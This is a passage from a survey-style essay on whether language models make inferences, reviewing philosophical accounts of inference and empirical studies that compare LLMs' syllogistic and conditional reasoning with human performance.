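Taschek's condition is about thinkers in general, but someone who can recognise mistakes might still have reached a particular conclusion without inferring it. Paul Boghossian gives the example of a depressed man who thinks that he is having fun, and immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

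Boghossian's (2014) explanation is that the man doesn't take the fun to support the conclusion about suffering. In his view, to infer something you must take your premises to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This is the *taking condition*, and it doesn't require the premises to be good. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) says he is interested in inference even when it is unjustified, so the people who concluded that the hand held a ten could still have been inferring.

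The condition also helps explain why we criticise people for their inferences. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris points out that we may call someone hasty or biased for making a bad inference, whereas misreading a person's face is more like falling for an optical illusion. He thinks the difference is that an inference expresses the person's own view of the evidence.

A language model would meet the condition only if it had some state that represented the premises as supporting the conclusion, and that state produced the conclusion. Printing "therefore" wouldn't be enough, because the word is common in the text the model learned from.

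The taking condition leads to two regresses. The first arises if "taking" means believing that the premises support the conclusion. That belief can justify the inference only if it is itself justified. If its justification comes from another inference, that inference needs a justified belief of its own, and so on.

Boghossian avoids this by treating the taking as an intuition, a conscious impression that needs no justification. But the thinker still has to put the intuition to use:

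1. P supports Q.
2. P.
3. So Q.

This is another inference, so it seems to need another taking, just as Carroll's tortoise always needed another premise. Boghossian replies that some states guide us without any inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left plays one when it does, without inferring that she should.

Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, answers that the player does make an inference, but too quickly to be conscious of it. The player hits a backhand because they believe the ball is coming to their left, and wouldn't have hit one without that belief. Smithies admits that this doesn't prove Boghossian's idea incoherent. But nobody has yet given a convincing example of the kind of state it needs.

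Smithies also objects that the condition is too demanding. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know by inference that her father is home, though she has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian could say that toddlers aren't really inferring, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. But we don't hold them responsible for their actions either, and a toddler can still act for a reason, such as choosing chocolate ice cream because she likes it. Smithies concludes that inference, unlike responsibility, doesn't require an ability to reflect on one's reasons.

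The taking condition may not separate inference from association. Suppose the depressed man does take his own enjoyment as support for his gloomy conclusion about suffering, and this taking sets off a chain of associations that ends with him believing the conclusion. He meets the condition as stated, but he hasn't inferred anything. The taking has to cause the belief in the right way, and Boghossian doesn't say what that way is.

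Smithies doesn't say either, and doubts that anyone can define it. This limits how much his account helps with language models. It removes one obstacle, since a model wouldn't have to represent the premises as supporting the conclusion. But the thinker, not just some part of the thinker's brain, must still represent the premises and conclusion, and Smithies suggests that this may require them to be accessible to consciousness. A toddler presumably meets that requirement, but nobody knows whether a model could.

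### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, offer an account that researchers could test without settling questions about consciousness. They describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that people weren't aware of it. This made q come to mind more easily, but flashing q did not do the same for p. A simple association between p and q should work in both directions, so people seem to have followed a rule for "if" without noticing.

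On this account, a step from one thought to another is a *bare inferential transition* when it meets three conditions:

- Both thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as the words in a sentence do.
- A rule built into the system leads from one to the other because of that structure. For example, a rule might lead from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and work equally well for green chairs.
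- Nothing else intervenes to produce the step.

The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule or believe it is good, so there is no regress. A built-in rule must describe what the system would do if nothing interfered. A *rich* inferential transition also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the step. A logician who rejects modus ponens in theory might still make bare transitions by it, but these wouldn't be rich.

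To apply this to a model, researchers have to look inside it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, discusses a network that other researchers trained to find the values of variables in short programs. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, the network has to work out that c is 5. It first used shortcuts that depended on particular contents, then developed a general procedure that worked for any variables and values. The researchers confirmed this by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects. The network was a *transformer*, the same basic design as a language model, so networks of this kind can learn to follow general rules.

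Models trained on ordinary text are harder to study. Millière and Buckner report evidence that some of them have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that a model's knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. If so, these models resemble Evans and colleagues' students, who often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count this as a *misinference*, because the model has the rule but another part of the system interferes with it. Such a model could be a reasoner that makes mistakes, but it is unclear whether its internal states have the sentence-like structure that their account requires.

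### Could a model only associate?

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that ChatGPT doesn't think, because if it did it would be rational, and it isn't. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that bad inferences are still inferences, so anything irrational must be thinking. But they suspect that language models are arational rather than irrational. In their view, if the models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

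Their test for whether a step in thought is an inference or an association is what can change it. If you learned that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But if you once vomited after eating a fish dish, its smell may still make you feel sick after you learn that someone had poisoned it. Reasons don't remove an association, but two kinds of conditioning can: *extinction*, which repeatedly presents one thing without the other, and *counterconditioning*, which attaches an opposite value to it.

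Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways to change what a model does:

- Further training on text, which they regard as extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop after enough ordinary sentences.
- Rewards and penalties in post-training, which they regard as counterconditioning.
- Adjusting settings such as *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. This doesn't target any particular step in thought, so it shows nothing about what kind of step it was.
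- Chatting, which looks like giving the model reasons.

They reject the last of these because a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a conversation. They think a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be stored in its weights. So nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs, and nobody can act on a reason they don't believe.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a step that training changes need not be an association. The network that learned to look up variables also learned through training of this kind, and it ended up with a general rule. The argument therefore depends entirely on what models do while chatting, and Gottlieb and colleagues concede that some of that doesn't look much like association. For example, a model told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. The temporary states that a model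 computes while reading a conversation might also let it respond to reasons, whether or not we call them beliefs. Similarly, a person who forgot every conversation overnight could still follow an argument during the day.

### What self-correction would show

If a model withdraws the claim about the ten after seeing a hand without one, it appears to meet Taschek's condition. But it may withdraw any answer that a user questions. To check for this, a tester should also challenge its correct answers with bad arguments, such as "the king matches the second half of the sentence, so there must be a ten". A model that withdraws its answers under both kinds of challenge is responding to disagreement rather than logic. The tester should also use new puzzles, since the model may have been trained on corrections of the famous ones.

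A model that passed the test would be telling good objections from bad ones. That would be fairly strong evidence against the view that it only associates, and it would give someone who holds the constitutive view a reason to count it as a thinker. Passing wouldn't show that the model had taken its premises to support its original answer, because the correction is new text that the model might produce in a different way. The test also couldn't establish the model's sincerity, which Taschek's condition requires.

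Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a more general test. An AI system is committed to a norm, including a norm of rationality, if it can keep performing well at the relevant goal by changing itself appropriately. A model that corrects one answer when told to and then repeats the mistake in the next puzzle would fail this test.

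Failing a test of self-correction is also hard to interpret. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring too quickly that a model lacks an ability. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. People fail in odd ways too. Some of Wason's students kept defending the wrong choice of cards, and nobody concluded that they weren't thinkers, so one stubborn mistake shouldn't disqualify a model from being one either.

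### Logic in public

One can apply logical norms to a language model without first deciding what happens inside it. Peter Milne starts from assertion, which offers claims for other people to use as evidence. Anyone who asserts something should stand by what follows from it, or take it back if they can't. From this, Milne concludes that logic also governs belief, or at least those beliefs that a person treats as evidence. Catarina Dutilh Novaes holds that the norms of logic belong first to dialogue between people, and that a person reasoning alone follows rules taken from dialogue.

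Suppose a railway company's chatbot tells a passenger that every train to Leeds stops at York, that the 10:15 goes to Leeds, and that the 10:15 doesn't stop at York. The passenger can object that these claims are inconsistent without knowing anything about neural networks. Passengers need to be able to rely on what the chatbot tells them, and they can't rely on all three claims because at least one must be false.

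It is harder to say who is obliged to correct the conflict. A chatbot can notice and correct it, but being sensitive to a norm doesn't make the chatbot answerable for breaking it. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies Jürgen Habermas's ethics of discussion and concludes that chatbots aren't proper participants, because they adapt to what users type but don't reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* describes their statements as simulations of assertion. If that is right, the company is a better candidate than the chatbot to be answerable for the timetable.

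*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the more radical view that these outputs have no meaning, though it accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Even if that is right, the passenger has three English sentences that can't all be true when read in the ordinary way. The charge of inconsistency would still apply to the sentences as readers understand them, but not to anything the chatbot meant.

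### How philosophers of AI divide

Millière and Buckner think much of the disagreement about whether models reason comes from different definitions of reasoning. If reasoning requires a thinker who has beliefs and takes some of them to support others, they consider the case for models "somewhat tenuous". If it requires only general procedures that operate on structured representations, they find increasing evidence that transformers can reason in principle, though not necessarily in practice. They are also cautious about chains of thought, which can be invalid even when the answer is right.

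Other recent work fits this pattern fairly well. *Language and Thought* (2025) deliberately requires only reasonably good inferences across most subjects that people can reason about, and finds that language models meet this low standard. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) holds that models reason even though they don't understand anything in the demanding philosophical sense. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is more sceptical. A model may write "fire" after "smoke" because the words often occur together, and the paper accepts a comparison with human inference only as an analogy.

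Philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give our ordinary descriptions of models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we should take them literally, so if a model answers questions, it must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Grzankowski and colleagues argue more modestly that everyday practice gives us some reason, which further evidence could override, to credit models with beliefs and desires. The modest view seems better, because people don't always mean such descriptions literally, as when they say that a satnav "thinks" they are in a field. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) suggests borrowing from social scientists, who have long had to decide whether strange behaviour in another culture is irrational or only looks that way to outsiders.

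Better performance alone is unlikely to end the dispute. Boghossian's condition is about how a model reaches a solution, and solving a problem does not by itself show that the model meets it. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still described the scientific interpretation of such systems as bewildering.

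### Judgments that need a reasoner

Whether logical norms apply to a model therefore depends on which judgment we want to make about it.

| Judgment | What must be true |
|---|---|
| This argument is invalid. | The sentences have a meaning, if only for their readers. |
| These answers are inconsistent. | The same. |
| The model has inconsistent beliefs. | Some of its internal states aim at truth. |
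| The model made an invalid inference. | It moved from the premises to the conclusion in the right kind of way. |
| The model should have known better. | It can reflect on its reasoning and change it. |

The first two judgments can be made whether or not the model reasons. A proof in a book is valid or invalid even though the book doesn't reason, and an examiner can mark a model's proof the same way. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with what most people infer by counting both sets of answers.

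The other judgments are about the model itself. Evershed's rule, for example, forbids coming to believe a conclusion through an invalid deduction, so it can't apply to something that has no beliefs or makes no deductions. Of the three jobs Steinberger distinguished, evaluation requires only the text, but blame and advice require a reasoner. Telling a model to look for a hand without a ten may well improve its answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model understood and followed the advice, because changing the input to a device can also improve its output.

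## Language models tested against logic and against people, 2022–2026

From 2022 on, researchers gave language models many of the puzzles that psychologists had given people since the 1960s, and compared the models' answers with the logically correct ones and with people's.

### Content effects in early models

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of three familiar kinds, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They gave the same problems to the models and to nearly a thousand people in Britain.

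- Comparisons: complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then …" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles".
- Syllogisms: decide whether an argument is valid, such as "All students read; some people who read are professors; so some students are professors". (It isn't.)
- Wason's selection task: choose two of four cards to check a rule. Some rules were realistic, such as one about passengers leaving the US having to show a passport. Others were arbitrary, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions.

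People and models did well on the comparisons, and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. Realistic rules made the selection task easier for people and for three of the models, with weaker evidence of the same effect in the other two.

On the selection task, the models were right more often than people and made different mistakes. Most people did no better than if they had picked two cards at random, which gives the right answer one time in six. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions (E and 5 in Wason's version). The models made this mistake less often but were more likely to pick a card like C, which can't break the rule.

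These models did not write out any reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, after correcting for how common each phrase was in general. Without the correction, several models classified every syllogism as valid. The accuracy figures therefore depend on the scoring method, but the content effect depended on it less, since it still appeared in the models whose verdicts varied.

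Lampinen and colleagues suggested two possible origins for the effect. The models may have copied people's bad inferences from the training text, or they may have learned to predict believable statements because most text is believable, just as people learn to expect what they meet most often. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, kept believability out of the problems by using words with no obvious connection, such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers". The two premises of a syllogism can combine in 64 ways, and the researchers filled in each combination with 30 sets of words, which gave 1,920 problems. They prompted four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, to reason step by step and then choose one of eight conclusions or "nothing follows".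 They compared the answers with those of 139 people in an earlier experiment.

A conclusion follows in 27 of the 64 combinations. On these, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. The models also made some of the mistakes people commonly make. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because some artists may be chemists without being bakers. If there are some bakers, it does follow that some chemists are not artists, but people gave this answer only 3% of the time.

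Nothing follows from the other 37 combinations, but the models almost never gave that answer. If the best model had got all of these wrong, its accuracy over the whole set would have been 0.75 × 27/64, or about 32%. People are also reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but much less so. The finding that larger models are more logical than people therefore holds only for problems with a valid conclusion. A test made up of such problems can't catch a reasoner that always draws a conclusion, which is the mistake that matters in the card problem. The prompt was part of the cause, however, since Eisape and colleagues found that a different prompt did get models to answer "nothing follows".

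### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of the content effect inside newer models. They used 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world ("some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("some dogs are cats"). The models judged each argument valid or invalid, either immediately or after writing a chain of thought.

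The researchers measured the content effect by comparing a model's accuracy on four types of argument:

content effect = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)].

Here "plausible" describes the conclusion, and each term is the share of arguments of that type that the model judged correctly. The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model calls every plausible conclusion valid and every implausible one invalid. The same formula can be applied to the students Evans and colleagues tested in 1983. The next table compares them with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

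| Share judged correctly | Students, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 46% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 8% | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.65 | 0.348 | 0.096 |

The comparison is rough because the students and the model judged different arguments, but the model was much less biased than the students even when it answered immediately. Writing out its reasoning removed most of the remaining bias. In a second model, Qwen3-14B, writing out the reasoning reduced the content effect from 0.213 to 0.014.

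The formula does not show that the students and Qwen3-14B made different kinds of mistakes. The students' main weakness was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B, when answering immediately, judged 91% of those arguments correctly. Its more common mistake was rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions, of which it judged only 61% correctly.

A model can also have a content effect of zero and still reason terribly. If it calls every argument valid, for example, plausibility makes no difference to its answers. The organisers of a 2026 competition on syllogisms therefore combined accuracy and content effect into one score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, the score was accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so any content effect reduced a system's score below its accuracy.

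To see where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each stage of processing a text. They averaged the activations from just before the answer "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". The difference is a direction, the way the numbers shift when the model is about to answer "valid" rather than "invalid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by having the model judge single statements true or false.

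The validity and plausibility directions were similar, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had almost no similarity to the directions for two other distinctions, one of which was between harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity, the model often changed its verdict. Using the validity direction had the same effect on plausibility judgments, so the overlap can influence answers. Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects.

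Writing a chain of thought reduced the content effect but did not make the two directions less similar. Perhaps the written steps usually determine the verdict before the model gives it, so plausibility influences it less. That is only a guess, because the researchers measured activations just before the answer and not while the model was writing.

They also tried to separate validity from plausibility directly. They took the model's average activations when judging validity, subtracted its average activations when judging plausibility, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activations while it judged arguments. Without any chain of thought, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072. Its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the change must have introduced nearly as many mistakes as it removed, leaving the mistakes more evenly spread between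 plausible and implausible conclusions. Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its accuracy rose more.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text are also sound. People rarely write out valid arguments with false premises outside logic textbooks. A model could then learn that good arguments have true conclusions without learning that a true conclusion isn't what makes an argument valid. This fits the second of Lampinen and colleagues' explanations, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the training text.

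*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (November 2026) tested models on chains of comparisons, for example between the populations of US states. A problem might reverse the real order by stating that Wyoming has more people than Ohio and Ohio more than Texas, then ask how Wyoming compares with Texas. Models were less accurate on these reversed problems, but they improved when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is consistent with earlier evidence.

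### Predicting which mistakes models make

Richardson and colleagues looked beyond the content effect, which is one human weakness, and asked whether models go wrong where a theory of human reasoning predicts that people will. They used the *erotetic theory* ("erotetic" means "about questions"), which Mascarenhas and Koralus had used to explain the card experiments. According to the theory, people given the problem about Mary's ace treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and Sally's king as the reply. The king matches the answer in which Mary has an ace, so they drop the one in which John has a queen.

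Dropping possibilities early saves effort, but here it discards the one that matters. A reasoner can recover it by asking another question, such as whether John has a queen. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who raises enough questions of this kind will meet the usual standards of rationality. The theory explains good and bad answers by the same process, as Lipps thought psychology should.

Because the theory exists as a computer program, the researchers could generate new problems and know in advance which fallacy it predicted for each. They made 383 problems, set in twelve themes. In one problem, an alchemist has found either that cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or that the two substances have another pair of magical properties. The researchers asked the models what followed and told them that the answer might be nothing. Another language model translated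 the answers into logical notation for the program to check.

Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models, with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strongest. To measure each model's general ability, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models that ranked higher on the website were no more likely to be right, but a larger share of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts for people (ρ = 0.360, on a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly).

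This result is easy to exaggerate. The correlation is modest, and the share of errors that are human-like can rise without models committing more fallacies. If a model makes 60 mistakes in 100 answers and a later version makes 40, with 12 human-like mistakes each time, the share rises from 20% to 30% only because the later version makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Overall accuracy didn't improve with ability, so the number of human-like fallacies should have risen along with their share, but the researchers found no significant trend in it. The theory predicts a fallacy on every problem in the set, so the flat accuracy doesn't show how models do on ordinary logic problems.

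The order effect is better evidence that models and people reason alike in some way. People commit fewer of these fallacies when the premises are swapped, which the theory explains by saying that a king mentioned first can't answer a question that hasn't been asked yet. Swapping the premises also turned many of the models' fallacies into correct answers, including 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5. The drop in fallacies was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. These percentages may overstate the effect, because a model that gets a problem wrong once could get it right on a second attempt by luck.

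The results may not describe current models. The strongest models in the study date from early 2025, and the researchers limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, which is little for models that may need to list many possibilities. The theory predicts that raising more questions should prevent the fallacies, so the obvious next test is a longer limit. One model already avoided most of the fallacies, scoring 91.7%.

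Richardson and colleagues didn't identify a cause for the trend. They mention that developers may have trained stronger models on more human reasoning, including fallacies, or that post-training may make models reason alike. Neither explanation requires a model to list alternatives and eliminate them.

### Whether base models can make mistakes

Eisape and colleagues tested only base models. Chan and colleagues think it is wrong to treat such models' invalid conclusions as failures of reasoning. They compare base models to a program trained to tell harmless tumours from dangerous ones. If someone used its scans to guess patients' gender and found that it did worse with older patients, that wouldn't show that such programs are biased about gender, because nobody trained this one to predict gender. They consider validity just as incidental to a base model.

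They supported this with an experiment on 13 base models. There were 7,600 prompts like this one:

"If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"

Another 7,600 prompts had "Sam made dinner" as the second sentence. Most of the models tended to complete both kinds of prompt with the remaining half of the "if" sentence. They wrote "Sam made dinner" for the first kind, which is a valid conclusion, and "Ann had lunch" for the second, which is not. A few models fit this pattern less well, mainly because they garbled the words into sentences like "Ann had dinner".

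Chan and colleagues make a strong case that these models were filling in a pattern, but this doesn't show that base models are always insensitive to validity. When Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words in their syllogisms, the PaLM 2 models, including two base models, still told valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well. The text people are likely to write overlaps with logically valid text, so training a model to predict it can teach the model something about validity.

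The objection applies most directly to Eisape and colleagues' results. It may explain why PaLM 2 avoided the answer "nothing follows", since people seldom write out two premises and some reasoning and then conclude that nothing follows. But it can't account for the content effect. Two of Lampinen and colleagues' five models had been through post-training, and they showed no consistent difference from the others. One of them, Flan-PaLM 2, was a post-trained version of a base model in the same study and behaved much like it. All the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied had also been through post-training.

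Chan and colleagues are right that researchers can't assume a base model's habits will survive post-training, but in this case researchers checked, and the habit did survive. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between base and post-trained models is less sharp than it was, because developers now mix questions with correct answers into pretraining text. They reply that this text still includes faulty reasoning that nobody has removed, whereas developers choose post-training examples for being correct.

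### Mistakes in the marking

Another objection, which applies to post-trained models as well, is that the tests use the wrong standard. Defenders of human rationality often gave psychologists this reply, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that many alleged biases in language models can be vindicated in the same way as human ones were.

The content effect is a weak reason to judge AI by how people reason. Trusting believable conclusions may be sensible in daily life, but it doesn't show whether an argument is valid. Arguments containing "if" provide a stronger reason, because many tests grade them by a rule that most experts reject.

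Logicians call the "if" of classical logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, the *material conditional*. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost all consider it a poor account of the English word "if". Among other things, it makes these two arguments valid:

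- If it's raining, it's not raining hard. So if it's raining hard, it's not raining.
- If you strike the match, it will light. So if you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light.

Nobody should accept either inference, and the models that Holliday and colleagues tested mostly didn't. A tester who used the material conditional would have scored their correct answers as errors, because both inferences are valid on that reading of "if".

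Holliday and colleagues tested 29 language models on arguments using "if", "must" and "might". They asked the models whether the conclusion of each argument could be inferred from its premises. Each argument had 20 versions in ordinary words and 20 with invented words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"). On arguments that are uncontroversially valid or invalid, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5% of the time when it answered immediately, and the weakest did no better than guessing. Using a chain of thought improved the accuracy of nearly all the models, in a few cases by more than 20 percentage points.

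Some of the remaining mistakes are mistakes on any view of what "if" or "must" means. Suppose you have no idea whether your dog Fido is inside or in the garden, but he is certainly in one of the two. Consider this argument:

"Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden. It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden. So Fido is inside."

Both premises seem true. If Fido isn't inside, he must be in the garden, and since he might be inside, it's not the case that he *must* be in the garden. But you still don't know that he is inside. Many models accepted the argument, although they rejected a version whose second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden". They also agreed that if Fido might not be in the garden, then it's not the case that he must be there. These answers are inconsistent, because that last inference lets you derive the accepted version's premises from the rejected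 version's, and so reach the same conclusion.

Holliday and colleagues asked leading models all three questions in one conversation. The answers were still inconsistent much of the time, and how often depended on the order of the questions. The models may have learned that "A or B; not B; so A" is valid and applied it to any argument that looked similar, and the version with "might not" looks less similar.

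Another of their examples, from the philosopher Vann McGee, is about a basketball championship. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%, and that no other team can win.

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. (This is certain.)
2. The Warriors won't win. (The chance of this is 75%.)
3. So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

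The argument has the form of modus ponens. By Field's rule, the conclusion of a valid argument with these premises should have a probability of at least 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75. But if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will, and the Celtics' chance is only 5 in 30, or about 17%. So the argument seems invalid, at least if we measure confidence in an "if" sentence by supposing the first part and judging how likely the second part is. On the material reading, line 3 means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win. The chance of that is 75%, and the argument is valid.

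People notice that something is wrong with line 3. The models that had done best on the other arguments all accepted the inference when they answered immediately, and most still accepted it surprisingly often after a chain of thought. This is perhaps the hardest of the results to classify, because most theorists would call it an error, but a defender of the material conditional could call it a success.

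Theorists reject the material conditional largely because it clashes with what people accept on reflection. Human judgments therefore help set the logical standard for conditionals. Holliday and colleagues took those judgments from experts' reports in the literature and did not test participants. Frege could accept this role for human judgments, because they are evidence about what "if" means. Once that meaning is fixed, what people think of an argument doesn't affect whether it can have true premises and a false conclusion.

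Obligation and permission raise similar problems. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes two inferences on which the standard logic of obligation differs from the judgment of nearly everyone. "You may eat an apple or a banana" seems to imply that you may eat an apple, but the inference is invalid in that logic. The same logic allows "you must post the letter or burn it" to be inferred from "you must post the letter", which seems wrong to most people. A score on either inference means little unless the tester says whether the standard is logic or human judgment. The researchers also found a plainer fault, which is that even the best models were often inconsistent about whether an obligatory act is permitted, depending on whether the question contained "not".

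*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) treats this as a separate topic from the content effect, in which a model neglects the form of an argument and accepts it because the conclusion is believable. A model that concludes you may eat the apple may have understood the form and given the words their everyday meaning.

### Too logical for conversation

In some studies, models lose marks for sticking to logic. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50." The question is whether it is true, based on what Mary said, that Paul got €50. In another, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in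 the oven." The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

Suppose Mary says that Paul will get money if he mows, and that there is pizza if John is hungry. Logically, her statements don't settle whether Paul gets the money if he doesn't mow, or whether there is pizza if John isn't hungry. In conversation, we usually take the first to mean that Paul gets the money only if he mows, and the second to mean that there is pizza whether or not John wants it. Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as the right answer about the money and "yes" about the pizza. On problems like these, people gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for the first kind of sentence and 57% for the second.

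Models did much worse, in two ways. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the logical meaning of "if". Eight others, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer 97% of the time on questions like the one about the money and 17% of the time on questions like the one about the pizza. Models trained for reasoning did no better or worse overall than the rest.

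Morosi and colleagues conclude that models are good at literal meaning and poor at the inferences people draw from context. That seems fair for models like Llama 3.3, which applied one reading to sentences that people tell apart, but harsher on the models that stuck to the logic. The question began "Based on what Mary says", and a careful reader could reply that what she said doesn't settle it. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but sorted the models' answers only into true and false, so the scores don't show how often a model replied that the question was open.

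Comparing models with people also requires more than one expected answer per question. On sentences like the one about pizza, 43% of people's answers differed from the expected one. A model that always gave the expected answer would get full marks for human-like reasoning without matching how people as a group respond.

### Models meant to make human mistakes

Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* that a model of human reasoning succeeds only as far as it predicts the full spread of people's answers, including which wrong answers people give and how often.

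Scoring models by how closely they match human answers, rather than by logic, can reverse their ranking. On the problem about Mary's ace, about 60% of people say "yes", but the logically correct answer is "not necessarily". A model that always gives the correct answer differs from people by about 60 percentage points, while a model that always says "yes" is always wrong but differs by only about 40.

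A single model's answers tend to vary as little as one person's, or even less. To get more variety, Nighojkar and colleagues told models to answer as people with different personalities, defined by five traits that psychologists often measure, such as openness and conscientiousness. People and models rated whether one statement followed from another on a six-point scale, from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". A search program then set the weight of each personality's answers. The weighted mixture came closer to the spread of human answers than plain prompting did, and the open models Llama and Mistral did better than OpenAI's GPT models.

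The researchers wrote new questions because models have already learned the famous ones. When they asked ChatGPT about a well-known puzzle on the price of a bat and a ball, it gave the right answer, the usual wrong answer and an account of what psychologists conclude from it. A model could therefore reproduce people's mistakes on old puzzles by drawing on the literature, which wouldn't help anyone predict how people will answer a new one.

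Centaur, a model from 2025, has the broader aim of predicting human behaviour across many tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* argues that psychology needs theories that cover the whole mind, because most existing ones cover a single kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people make choices, but it doesn't explain how they learn, plan or explore. Since Centaur is meant to predict what people do, including their mistakes, matching a human error counts in its favour.

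Such a model would be useful if it predicted accurately, for instance for trying out an experiment before paying participants. Its accuracy would be weaker evidence about how people think, because a model can arrive at the same answers through a different process. One reason for caution is that early models, like people, did better on the selection task when the rules were realistic, but their errors often involved different cards from those people chose, which accuracy scores alone would not show.

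The aims of reasoning logically and reasoning like people also conflict. Eisape and colleagues calculated that a perfectly logical reasoner's answers to their syllogisms would match people's answers relatively poorly. Writing a chain of thought nearly removed the content effect from Qwen3-14B, which helps it judge arguments but makes it a poor stand-in for the students tested in 1983. A language model may therefore imitate survey participants better if it answers without reasoning first.

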